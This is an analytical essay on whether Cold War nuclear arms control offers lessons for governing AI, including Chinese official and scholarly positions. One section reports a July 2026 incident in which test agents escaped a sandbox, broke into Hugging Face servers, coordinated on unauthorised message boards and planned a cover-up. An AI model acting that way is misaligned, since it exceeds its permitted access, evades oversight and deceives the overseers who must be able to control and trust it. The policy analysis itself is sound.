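Six differences between AI and nuclear weapons could change the lessons of the Cold War, while many others leave them unchanged. Four of the six make agreement harder: private companies lead AI development, the technology is already profitable, countries may never have enough of it, and it advances quickly. The lack of a disaster like Hiroshima also removes a source of public pressure, though events in 2026 have supplied some. Only one difference clearly favours agreement: an AI system that escaped control would threaten the country that built it as well as its rivals.

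### Private companies lead

In 1946 the US government owned the nuclear material it was offering to hand over under the Baruch Plan. The Atomic Energy Act of that year gave a federal commission ownership of all fissionable material, as Vermeer (2024) recounts in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND. The leading AI laboratories are privately owned, so a president who wanted to put them under an international authority would first have to buy or seize them.

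Zaidi and Dafoe expect companies to keep advancing the science of AI whatever governments do. Kissinger and Allison, in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, add that firms in a "gladiatorial struggle" with each other will give too little weight to the national interest. The role of private companies is a strong argument against international ownership, but a weaker one against arms control. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, governments pass laws that bind private chemical companies and let inspectors into their plants.

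AI companies cannot easily agree among themselves to slow down. Népszava's *Zuckerberg nemet mondott az AI-fékre, de egyre többen tartanak a végső katasztrófától* (roughly, "Zuckerberg said no to the AI brake, but more and more people fear the final catastrophe") reports that in September 2026 Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI favoured slowing down, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not. It also says the American competition authority is wary of any coordination between companies that would need an exemption from antitrust law.

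Having private companies lead AI development has one advantage for a treaty, because more people outside government know how advanced the technology is. General Groves could stop scientists from challenging his estimate of the American lead. By contrast, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies have publicly asked the US government to join an international effort to limit the autonomous development of AI, according to Babel's *A fear of AI has overshadowed wars in the US* (2026).

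### A technology that already makes money

AI is already in use around the world, so broad limits would take something away from businesses and their customers. The consultants of 1946, by contrast, wrote rules for an atomic power industry before any atomic power stations existed. Even now, nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, as Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz point out in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). The later treaties disrupted commerce even less, since missile silos earn no revenue.

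Civilian and military AI are also hard to separate. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that nuclear technology has a clear line between civilian and military uses, while AI does not. A country can run a nuclear power station on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and the United States pursues arrangements of this kind with nearly 50 countries.

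But the consultants of 1946 did not find an easy line in nuclear technology either. Engineers and governments later made the line clearer through their choice of reactors and the terms on which they supplied fuel. Hatz describes a 2024 study by Hickey that draws a similar lesson from the INF Treaty and recommends designing AI systems so that inspectors can tell permitted ones from restricted ones. Nobody has yet shown that this would work for software.

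The profits also give negotiators something to trade. In O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz summarises, member states would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to states that stayed out. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose a similar "NPT+". Such offers could spread the dangerous technology they are meant to control. Vermeer writes that Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, although it also produced much of the system that now restrains them.

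### When does a country have enough?

Once a country has enough missiles to survive an attack and destroy the attacker, more missiles add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a plateau in the strategic value of nuclear weapons, and see no obvious equivalent for AI. If AI has no such plateau, a government that accepts a ceiling may be giving up a real advantage wherever the ceiling is set. This is a serious objection to copying SALT I, although the nuclear plateau did not automatically restrain anyone, and the combined US and Soviet arsenals grew after 1972.

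Kahn and Horowitz argue that even one old-fashioned atomic bomb changes a country's standing, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. If they are right, small violations of an AI treaty would matter less than a few hidden bombs, and inspectors could safely miss some. They accept that superintelligence might be an exception, giving its creator a lasting lead, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. If it is an exception, a single hidden project could decide the outcome, and inspectors would face the same problem that hidden bombs posed in 1946.

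The lack of a plateau also complicates the lesson about parity. Rough equality helped the superpowers agree on missiles, but Stafford and colleagues (2022), whose model Hatz summarises, find that a technology race is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. A country that is only slightly ahead could lose its lead by stopping to test its systems. In their model, spending on safety can sometimes increase the danger by encouraging people to deploy immature systems sooner. If China caught up with the United States, a treaty might look fairer to both, but the race could be most dangerous just before they signed it.

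### Less time to negotiate

The pace of AI development weakens both precedents. The planners of 1946 needed their facts about uranium to hold for only a decade or two, but that is a long time in AI. The later treaties took decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded roughly 12 years after Hiroshima, and Backovsky and Bryson, who defend the nuclear model in *Going Nuclear?*, concede that governments cannot take that long to set up a system of control for AI.

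Fast progress in AI favours agreements that officials can revise without negotiating a new treaty, for example by letting a technical body lower a limit on training. It doesn't mean that rules must wait until the future is clearer. According to RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the founders of the nuclear order were as uncertain about the prospects of nuclear energy as policymakers are today about the future of AI.

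### Did 2026 supply a visible danger?

In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe described the accident risks of AI as subtle, dependent on theory or "fantastic seeming". The world had seen what atomic bombs did to two cities before governments tried to control them, but there might be no such demonstration of future technologies. Vermeer doubted in 2024 that the public would ever fear AI as it feared nuclear weapons, but he thought a pause in AI research might have a better chance after an incident that made people "starkly aware of catastrophic risks".

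On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI code and data. Babel reports that the agents had been given the task of finding a file that did not exist, and that they broke into several of the company's servers in less than 13 hours. OpenAI took almost a week to find the agents and shut them down. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* says that outside investigators found about 1,200 agents coordinating on message boards they had built without permission, where they also planned a cover-up. Anthropic then disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta disclosed one case.

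The political effects were quick. Besides the employees' statement, there was a US bill to let the Department of Homeland Security slow or shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario", according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* (2026). The head of Hugging Face wanted companies to report such attacks publicly but did not endorse the bill.

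People still disagree about what the attack showed. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and doubted there would be another warning as clear. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, replies that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, which followed a logical path to an outside server. Higgins adds that alarmed observers were repeating the industry's own story about its power. The Week's *Rogue AI* reports that some sceptics suspected a publicity stunt. Donald Trump called the doomsday warnings exaggerated and feared too much regulation would help China.

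Higgins's explanation does not make the event harmless, because an agent can do damage by pursuing its task through a badly guarded system without any wish to rebel. This is a large part of what researchers mean by losing control. But he is right that breaking into a company falls far short of overpowering a government. There were no reported deaths, and Australia's prime minister said that the data stolen in one of the other break-ins, at a government statistics site, were not confidential.

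So the danger is more visible than it was when Zaidi and Dafoe wrote, but nothing in 2026 was comparable to Hiroshima. Radioactive fallout may be a closer comparison, because it did limited harm and led slowly to a limited treaty. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died, and the resulting alarm helped build public support for the test ban of 1963.

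The July attack also gave rivals less reason to want the technology than Hiroshima did. Hiroshima demonstrated a weapon that did what its owners intended, and Stalin wanted one too. The AI system in the July attack hit the wrong target, although a military planner might still be impressed by how quickly it got in.

### A danger to its owner

A nuclear bomb may go off by accident, but it does not pursue a goal of its own. Zaidi and Dafoe think this probably makes nuclear accidents easier to prevent than AI accidents. If a superintelligence escaped control, its builder might suffer as much as everyone else, which changes what a government can gain by breaking an agreement.

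Suppose a government gives a score of +10 to being the only one with a superintelligence it controls, −20 to its rival being in that position, and −100 to any superintelligence escaping. If nobody builds one, the score is 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and the chance of an escape is the same whoever wins. The government's average scores are then:

| What happens | 5% chance of escape | 20% chance of escape |
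|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only this government builds | +4.5 | −12 |
| Both race | −9.75 | −24 |
| Only the rival builds | −24 | −36 |

At 5%, the government does best by cheating while its rival keeps the agreement, so each side needs inspectors to keep the other from cheating. At 20%, neither wants to build as long as it believes the other has stopped. The change comes at about 9%, where the gain from winning no longer outweighs the risk. Above that, inspectors would still be useful, but mainly to reassure each side that the other had stopped.

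In both columns, though, a country does better by racing than by standing aside if its rival will build anyway. So the danger makes a joint halt more attractive without giving either country a reason to stop alone. Much also depends on what officials believe. A government that puts the risk at 5% if its own engineers build AI and 20% if its rival's do will still want to build it, and may even think that doing so protects the world. Incidents like the one in July could make an agreement easier to reach by making officials less confident in their own laboratories.

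### How much can one case show?

Even where the technologies are alike, the Baruch Plan is a single case, and one failure is weak evidence about how often such plans fail, however much historians know about it. For example, if you thought it equally likely that plans for full international control succeed one time in ten or one time in three, you would give the next plan about a 22% chance. Seeing one plan fail would lower that only to about 20%.

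This is why Zaidi and Dafoe look more to how people made decisions in the 1940s than to the result. The period was also unusual. The negotiators were recent allies who had just come through a catastrophic war, but they had incompatible economic systems and knew little about each other. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that relations between the great powers had become much less zero-sum. That would favour agreement today, though the dispute over chips has made relations between the United States and China more zero-sum again.

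The later treaties add more cases, but the same two governments made most of them, so they are not independent tests either.

#### What 43 studies did with the comparison

Hatz's review shows how researchers have used this limited history. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and reports, then followed up their references. She kept works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history or ideas. She left out those that did not examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, made no recommendations, or only wanted to extend existing agreements to particular uses of AI. Her 43 works fall into four areas:

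- the early development of a powerful technology, including secrecy and the plans of 1946
- international security, including races and deterrence
- international institutions and agreements, often with the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model
- safety regulation within one country, with lessons from nuclear power on inspection, liability and the reporting of accidents

Hatz finds the last group quite optimistic. One proposal in that group would require AI developers to show that certain risks stay below a set level, as nuclear operators must. A government can adopt such a rule without persuading a rival, so the Baruch Plan's failure is weak evidence against it.

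Her main finding is that the comparison often does not depend on AI closely resembling nuclear weapons. Researchers use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn what may fail, and to open discussion of bolder policies. This is persuasive for concepts and bold policies, since people can borrow an idea and then test it on AI, but warnings require a closer resemblance. The Baruch Plan's failure is a warning against one-sided terms for AI only if a rival would react to them as Moscow did.

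Researchers who thought the comparison useless had little reason to write the kind of study she was looking for, so we can't estimate from the 43 works how many experts reject it.

### Does the comparison mislead governments?

Kahn and Horowitz reject the nuclear model for AI, at least for non-proliferation. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, but in their view chips do not, because smugglers already move them, Chinese companies may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Export controls can therefore delay the spread of the technology but cannot stop it.

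Critics of an "IAEA for AI" argue that pursuing one takes effort away from more practical work. They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and national regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which set standards for widely used technologies.

Their argument is strong against a plan to keep AI from most of the world for decades, but weaker against an agreement between the United States and China to limit their own largest projects, which wouldn't require either to stop every other country from getting chips. They also give no example of nuclear proposals crowding out work on standards, and governments can pursue both. Aviation standards work largely because airlines and governments want planes to land safely in other countries. A government that hoped to win an AI race by breaking a rule would need a stronger reason to follow it.

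Backovsky and Bryson had already answered part of this criticism. They accept that AI differs from nuclear technology but think the differences matter less for governance than critics suppose, since computing needs physical machines, space and energy. They find the useful lesson in how the International Atomic Energy Agency works. It combines technical and political functions, and its staff are independent enough to contradict a powerful member. Its head did so in 2003, when he told the Security Council that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

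They contrast it with the Global Partnership on AI, founded in 2020, where Bryson was one of the first experts. At the Trump administration's insistence, its terms barred it from developing high-level norms or policy, and its steering committee took this to mean that experts should not study governance at all. An AI body can therefore avoid the nuclear model and still achieve little. This example supports their case for independence, but it does not show that the United States or China would grant it.

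### What other technologies suggest

Vermeer compares nuclear technology with three others whose governance people have proposed as a model for AI.

| Technology | How people governed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | States controlled materials and agreed not to spread weapons | Ten states have built the bomb, far fewer than many feared, but the risk of nuclear war remains |
| Internet | The US government paid for early research, then left standards to private groups | Fast innovation, with less government control |
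| Encryption | The United States restricted exports of strong products | Determined users still got them, and American companies probably lost sales |
| Genetic engineering | Scientists paused some experiments and agreed on safety rules in 1975 | The first pause held, but a Chinese scientist announced gene-edited babies in 2018 |

Encryption is the closest precedent for a finished AI model, because both are software that people can copy. American export restrictions on encryption did lasting damage at home: engineers built deliberately weak versions into products for export, and researchers were still finding security holes connected with them in 2023. Vermeer concludes that governments should be wary of any plan that depends on controlling the spread of software or model weights.

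Genetic engineering offers more hope for a pause. In the early 1970s scientists worried that some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, might create microbes that caused cancer. They stopped those experiments voluntarily, and about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on how to resume. Few researchers worked in the field, and they were discussing a narrow safety problem. AI is a much larger and more commercial field, and some of the researchers and executives who signed the 2023 call for a pause carried on regardless. Asilomar also did not stop the Soviet state from building a secret biological weapons programme in the same years.

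Vermeer thinks a nuclear-style system could suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor. If dangerous AI becomes cheap to develop, he looks instead to genetic engineering, where scientists and trusted public bodies worked out shared rules. A single system could move from the first category to the second. Governments might be able to control the data centre that trains it, but have to rely on much weaker safeguards once others can copy it or train something similar on ordinary computers.

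## How do Chinese officials and scholars see the Cold War model?

Chinese officials want the United Nations to make the rules for military AI, and they object to any arrangement that would preserve an American lead. China spent most of the Cold War outside the US–Soviet agreements and often denounced them. Chinese scholars disagree about the Cold War model. Some study the US–Soviet talks to prepare China for talks of its own, others would borrow only the parts of the model that lower the risk of war, and others think comparing AI with nuclear weapons is a trap.

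### Outside the US–Soviet bargain

China voted for the Baruch Plan in December 1946, but its delegate represented the Nationalist government, which the Communists drove from the mainland three years later. The People's Republic did not take China's seat at the United Nations until 1971.

Beijing at first relied on Soviet help to develop its atomic bomb. According to Beijing, in June 1959 Moscow tore up their 1957 agreement on new weapons. When the Soviet Union was considering a partial test ban, Beijing warned it in a series of memoranda not to take on obligations on China's behalf, according to a document in the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

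The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union concluded the test ban on 25 July 1963. Six days later, Beijing condemned it and proposed that all countries ban and destroy nuclear weapons completely. In *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the first steps Beijing wanted, including an end to all nuclear tests, the closure of foreign military bases, and a nuclear-free zone covering the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. Premier Zhou Enlai then wrote to every head of government to propose a conference.

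China's proposal was much like Gromyko's of 1946. Both governments were still building their first bomb when they called for a general ban, which would have required their rivals to give up far more. The ministry lists no inspections among China's proposed first steps, and China continued building its bomb.

Chinese leaders made the same case in private. According to the archive's *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi* (1963), Chen told Pakistan's ambassador on 12 August that China could not sign the treaty because it was "targeted against us". He argued that it would create an American and Soviet monopoly by making underground tests legitimate. He hoped Pakistan would stay out or at least attach conditions. Chen was lobbying, so he may not have revealed everything he thought.

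He was partly right about the treaty's purpose. Kennedy hoped to slow China's programme, and he had his negotiator, Averell Harriman, sound out Khrushchev about it, without success. But China refused to sign the treaty, so it was not bound by it, and it exploded its first bomb above ground on 16 October 1964.

The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued that day, called the test ban "a big fraud" and pointed out that the United States had carried out several dozen underground tests since signing it. It also argued that a Chinese bomb would help disarmament: "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty." Once their opponents had the bomb too, the statement said, nuclear blackmail would work less well and the chances of a complete ban would improve. This is the opposite of the reasoning behind non-proliferation. The US–Soviet talks partly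 support it, since Washington and Moscow limited their missiles only after the Soviet Union had caught up, but they never came close to a complete ban.

China also promised in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Two years later, the American ambassador asked whether China would consider a mutual no-first-use promise in connection with the test ban. According to Papers Past's *Limited Test Ban*, a June 1966 press report, the *People's Daily* called the offer a fraud meant to draw China into the treaty. China said it would not join the treaty under any circumstances, or attend any disarmament conference.

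### Joining later

China joined the NPT in March 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. Beijing had regarded the treaty as another superpower monopoly, and the Nationalists on Taiwan had already signed it in China's name. Weakness alone does not explain the delay, because China had tested a bomb before the treaty's 1967 cut-off and could have joined in 1968 and kept its weapons. By 1992 the Soviet Union had dissolved, and France, the other holdout among the five recognised nuclear powers, joined the same year.

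China was also slow to stop testing. Its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1996) announced a test on 8 June and also supported a ban on all tests. China suspended testing on 30 July. According to Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing*, Beijing declared that after more than thirty years of effort it had an effective force for self-defence.

| Date | What was on offer | What China had | What China did |
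|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | No bomb yet | Denounced it and never joined |
| 1968 | NPT | A small arsenal | Stayed out until 1992 |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | A tested force it called effective | Finished its tests, then signed in September but has not ratified |
| 2019 | Talks with the United States and Russia on limits | About 300 warheads, against about 4,000 each | Refused |

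China has tended to accept restrictions once it no longer needed what they forbade. Other nuclear powers have done the same. The United States gave up testing in the atmosphere when it could continue underground.

### Why China refuses to limit its arsenal

Donald Trump proposed three-way arms control to China's vice premier, Liu He, during trade talks in April 2019. In a 2021 Chinese article, *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, Wu explains that Beijing refused because its arsenal was so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The government still takes this position. In a 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, China's State Council Information Office says that the countries with the largest arsenals must first make "drastic and substantive reductions", and that the others should join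 the negotiations "when conditions are ripe".

Chinese officials worry that an agreement made while China is weaker would keep it weaker. A common saying in China is that those who fall behind get beaten. Wu, a security expert at Renmin University in Beijing, gives a more specific reason based on American missile defences.

Suppose an American first strike destroyed 90% of the warheads that could reach the United States. A country that began with 1,500 would have 150 left, and a country that began with 100 would have 10. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles. If it fired four at each incoming warhead and always succeeded, it could stop 11 warheads, which is about 7% of the larger country's retaliation and all of the smaller country's. Halving both arsenals would leave 75 and 5 warheads after the same strike, so an equal percentage cut would not help the smaller country.

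These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a freeze would affect the two countries differently. The smaller one could build more warheads or ask for limits on missile defences, as in the ABM Treaty. Wu notes that the United States has refused to accept any such limits, which leaves China with a reason to build more warheads.

China also benefited from being outside the US–Soviet treaties. In the white paper, the government blames "a certain country", meaning the United States, for leaving the ABM and INF treaties, neither of which included China. The ABM Treaty limited the defences that most threatened China's small arsenal, while the INF Treaty stopped the United States from deploying a kind of missile that China was free to build. According to Wu, the Trump administration cited China's freedom to build these missiles as one reason for withdrawing from the INF Treaty.

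China's argument that its arsenal is too small for it to join arms control talks has no clear end point. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said that China would join talks the next day if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen. Wu reports that scholars' estimates of the Chinese arsenal rose from 240 warheads in 2011 to 350 in 2020, and SIPRI put it at about 600 in January 2025. In the white paper the government gives no total and promises only to keep its arsenal at the "minimum level required for national security", a standard it could still claim to meet with 1,000 warheads.

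#### Does China oppose inspection?

China opposes the kind of inspection that the United States and Russia used for missiles. Wu explains that China's nuclear forces survive by hiding and moving, so inspectors who learned where they were could help an enemy destroy the forces, an example of the transparency–security trade-off. American and Russian counting rules would not work well either. Wu calculates that China would have had almost no deployed warheads under those rules, because it keeps most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime.

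China accepts frequent inspections of its chemical industry. By the end of 2024, according to the State Council Information Office, it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian plants. The government says no other member has received more. It also supports adding verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. Chemical inspections follow the same rules in every member country and do not reveal where China's missiles are.

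Beijing might therefore accept inspectors from an international body at commercial data centres more readily than American inspectors at military ones. This is a guess, because China has not proposed inspections of either.

### What the government proposes for AI

China presented its paper on military AI at a UN conference on conventional weapons on 13 December 2021. China asked governments, especially those of major powers, to be prudent with military AI and not to seek absolute military advantage from it. Zhu Rongsheng, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (2021; roughly, "The challenges of militarised AI and how China and the US might respond together") that the paper came shortly after NATO's first AI strategy and new Pentagon guidelines on responsible AI.

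Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, five days after Kissinger and Allison published their article. Their article put a deal between Washington and Beijing first, while Xi wanted a greater voice for developing countries and discussions at the UN about a new international institution. He also opposed technological monopolies and exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI.

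In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. It would mainly coordinate policy and help more countries use AI. That makes it more like the American Atoms for Peace programme than like the authority Baruch proposed.

By November 2025, the Chinese government was treating AI as part of arms control. Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* compares that month's arms control white paper with those of 1995 and 2005 and finds that AI and technology controls are new subjects. The government says that people must control weapons systems and take final responsibility for them, and that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". It proposes no limit on compute or on any type of AI system, and no means of verification.

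This approach resembles China's nuclear policy, which favors promises about conduct over limits on the number of weapons. In 1994 China proposed a treaty against the first use of nuclear weapons, and in 2024 it called for one again. It has agreed with Russia to give notice of missile launches, and it notified other countries before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. In the white paper, China says that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most at present.

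Some of these measures would suit AI. For example, governments could warn each other about dangerous incidents without revealing how their systems work. A promise not to misuse AI would be much harder to check. The Chinese government also calls it hypocritical to provoke confrontation and create crises while asking others to reduce nuclear risks. American officials who offer a crisis hotline while tightening controls on chips can expect a similar answer.

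#### The other half of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

American supporters of chip controls want to keep a dangerous technology from spreading, so they emphasize the NPT's limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, while Chinese officials emphasize the access to peaceful technology that the treaty promised in return.

In the white paper, Chinese officials complain that some countries restrict peaceful science and technology "in the name of nonproliferation". Since 2021 China has sponsored UN resolutions in favor of removing undue restrictions on developing countries. It also objects to using export controls for "decoupling", or cutting economic ties.

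This argument appeals to countries that buy chips but cannot make them. But China has export controls of its own, and in the same white paper the government praises its Export Control Law and new rules on goods with military uses. It objects to controls it considers discriminatory, which in practice include the American restrictions on chips. The two halves of the bargain are also harder to separate for AI, because the same chips can serve a hospital or an army.

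#### Why the United Nations?

China said in 1963 that all countries should discuss nuclear weapons together, and it now says much the same about AI. Discussing AI at the UN has advantages for China. Many developing countries share its dislike of export controls, and it can veto binding decisions in the Security Council. UN discussions also move slowly, which suits China while it tries to catch up in chips.

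China prefers to work through the UN, but it has also made agreements directly with the United States. In June 1998 the two countries declared that they would not aim nuclear weapons at each other, and in 2024 Xi agreed with Joe Biden that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. For AI, China would be one of the two countries making the deal, a position it resented others holding in 1963. Because it publicly supports the UN, China would find it awkward to negotiate limits for other countries with the United States alone. An agreement that bound only the two of them would be easier to defend.

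### The nuclear analogy as a trap

The most thorough Chinese argument against the Cold War model is *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (roughly, "Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), by Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They accept that both technologies have civilian and military uses, might cause disasters, and arrived at a time of great-power rivalry. But they think these similarities are superficial, and that AI and nuclear technology are not alike merely because each stands out from other technologies of its time.

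Su and Jia emphasise three differences between AI and nuclear technology. First, AI spreads more easily, because researchers build on one another's open work and its value depends on many people using it. They compare it to solar power, which doesn't need the central control that nuclear power does. Second, people know less about AI's risks. A nuclear inspector knows what the danger is but may not know where it is, whereas AI regulators and companies, they argue, share a "common ignorance" of both. Third, governments already regulate AI in many different ways, so a single system modelled on nuclear controls would not fit.

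The second difference is a particular problem for arms control. Negotiators in 1972 could limit launchers because they knew what a launcher was and what it could do. If nobody can say which AI abilities will be dangerous, a treaty may restrict the wrong ones. Governments could still agree to report new dangers as they find them, which would require less foresight than a fixed limit.

#### Their case against the Cold War frame

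Su and Jia also reject the idea that the United States and China are repeating the US–Soviet contest. The two Cold War blocs hardly traded with each other, while the American and Chinese economies are closely connected and other countries matter more than they did then. They think talk of "winning" the technology competition makes an AI arms race more likely. They accuse American hawks of using the Cold War comparison to build support for a harder policy towards China.

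Their main example is an American rule of January 2025 on the export of AI chips and model weights, which they see as a Cold War-style attempt to shut out a rival. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, but other chip controls remained. They argue that blockades encourage the excluded country to develop its own technology, and cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released its models openly. They also warn that a system resembling the NPT would remind countries of the NPT's restrictions on latecomers, and that governments might then hurry to develop AI before the rules took effect.

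This last argument is persuasive because China did much the same before 1964, continuing its bomb programme while others agreed to restrict tests. But it also means that slow negotiation has a drawback, since countries that expect limits in five years can race until then.

Other parts of their argument are weaker. They say that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, drew on Kissinger and Allison's article when he called for an AI agency in July 2023, but the article came out three months later. They also observe that crises such as the Cuban missile crisis drove nuclear controls, while AI had not yet had a comparable crisis. The point about AI is less clearly true since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

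They recommend other comparisons, such as the internet, electricity and food safety, partly because these are less frightening. That seems a poor reason to choose a comparison. They rightly criticise people who pick historical examples to support a policy they already want, but picking examples to calm the public is a similar mistake. Food safety might be a good model for governing a medical chatbot but a bad one for governing a system that can break into computers on its own.

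Some writers outside China also reject the nuclear model. Su and Jia often cite Michael Horowitz, who made a similar argument about non-proliferation in AI Frontiers. They mostly object to attempts to stop AI from spreading, and say less about whether two governments could limit their own largest projects while continuing to trade.

### What other scholars would borrow

Wu is the most favourable to Cold War arms control, although he mentions AI only briefly. He lists AI with cyber and space technology among the fields where major powers urgently need to avoid an arms race. His main subject is how China should prepare for nuclear negotiations, which he thought in 2021 might soon be unavoidable.

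He sees self-interest rather than growing goodwill in the US–Soviet talks, which each side used to restrict the other's strengths and protect its own. He describes how Kissinger attached a demand for on-site inspections to two American proposals because he knew Moscow would refuse. The talks then returned to the plan Kissinger wanted. A Chinese negotiator who knows this story may suspect that an American demand for inspections is meant to fail.

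Wu still concludes that talks benefited both sides. In the 1960s, American intelligence could not tell whether a new Soviet air-defence system could also stop missiles. The United States began developing missiles with multiple warheads and added more than 100 warheads to its war plan to attack this system and Moscow's missile defences. It later learned that the air-defence system could not stop missiles. He argues that regular dialogue and data exchanges make such mistakes less likely. He also gives some credit for the treaties to unofficial meetings between scientists, especially the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957.

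He wants Beijing to publish the approximate number of its warheads and start designing its own proposals, including verification methods that would not expose its forces. He suggested that Chinese observers first watch American and Russian inspectors at work, but this is no longer possible because New START has since expired.

Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao use Cold War ideas but trust the United States less. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (roughly, "How America's military AI affects China–US strategic stability") (Ding and Jiang, 2025), they ask whether the technology makes either side more likely to strike first in a crisis, and whether it gives either side a reason to build more weapons. Strategists first asked these questions about missiles. Ding and Jiang think American military AI does both. They recommend that China greatly improve its own military AI while promoting global rules and looking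 for areas of cooperation with the United States.

The Cold War model also included building up arms while negotiating. Wu recalls that NATO decided in 1979 to prepare new missiles for Europe while negotiating over the Soviet ones already there. The INF Treaty followed eight years later, after the talks had collapsed once and Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power. Ding and Jiang's advice could therefore lead to an agreement, but it could also lead to the arms race that the Chinese government says it will not join.

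Zhu and colleagues at Tsinghua doubt that any single model will prevail soon. In *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* (roughly, "AI's challenges to international security and their governance"; Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2023), they identify three competing approaches. One borrows from arms control, another would ban lethal autonomous weapons entirely, and the third tries to guide how the technology develops.

Tsinghua also takes part in the kind of unofficial talks Wu recommends. Its Center for International Security and Strategy has held a dialogue on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* introduces joint work by American and Chinese participants. Scholars can keep meeting when official relations are bad, but they cannot commit either government to anything.

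### The Beijing statement of March 2024

The clearest Chinese support for the Cold War comparison comes from a meeting of scientists. Chinese and Western experts met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) series. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says that scientific and governmental coordination during the Cold War "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" and that humanity needs to coordinate again.

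Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* reports that 24 experts signed. They included Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua; and leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI, which helped organise the meeting. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were among the Western signatories.

They proposed five red lines that AI systems should not cross:

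- copying or improving themselves without human approval
- seeking undue power
- helping people make weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out serious cyberattacks on their own
- deceiving their developers or regulators about these abilities

The signatories praised Cold War coordination but did not endorse any particular treaty. Their red lines concern what AI systems can do, unlike SALT I, which limited the number of missile launchers on each side. An agreement based on these red lines would avoid the argument over who is ahead in chips, because the same prohibitions would apply to leading and weak companies. Inspectors would still need a test for each prohibited ability. The attack on Hugging Face came close to the fourth red line, and people could disagree about whether the damage was serious enough to count.

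Fu's signature is striking because the statement praised coordination that included a test ban the Chinese government had called a fraud. But she had retired from her ministry by then and did not sign on the government's behalf. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, senior Chinese officials met the group on the second day and were enthusiastic about the statement. The organisers had an interest in reporting enthusiasm, and it would not mean that the officials had adopted the statement.

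The group became more specific at a meeting in Venice that September. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes a plan for countries' AI safety authorities to make agreements on preparing for emergencies. They would commit to measures such as registering models and disclosing information about them. These commitments are much more like confidence-building measures than ceilings on weapons, which makes them closer to what Beijing already accepts.

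Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, supports a similar approach. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, argued at the 2024 Seoul AI summit that uncertainty about advanced AI was a reason for precaution and international red lines. Su and Jia start from much the same uncertainty but advise people to learn to live with it.

### Who speaks for China?

Only the official texts state what the government is prepared to say in public, but they leave much out. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, worked from the Chinese version and warned that the white paper might disappoint readers who hoped for more openness about the nuclear arsenal. Wu had asked for the number of warheads four years earlier, but the government still did not disclose it. Chinese scholars can evidently criticise official secrecy in print, but officials do not necessarily take their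 advice.

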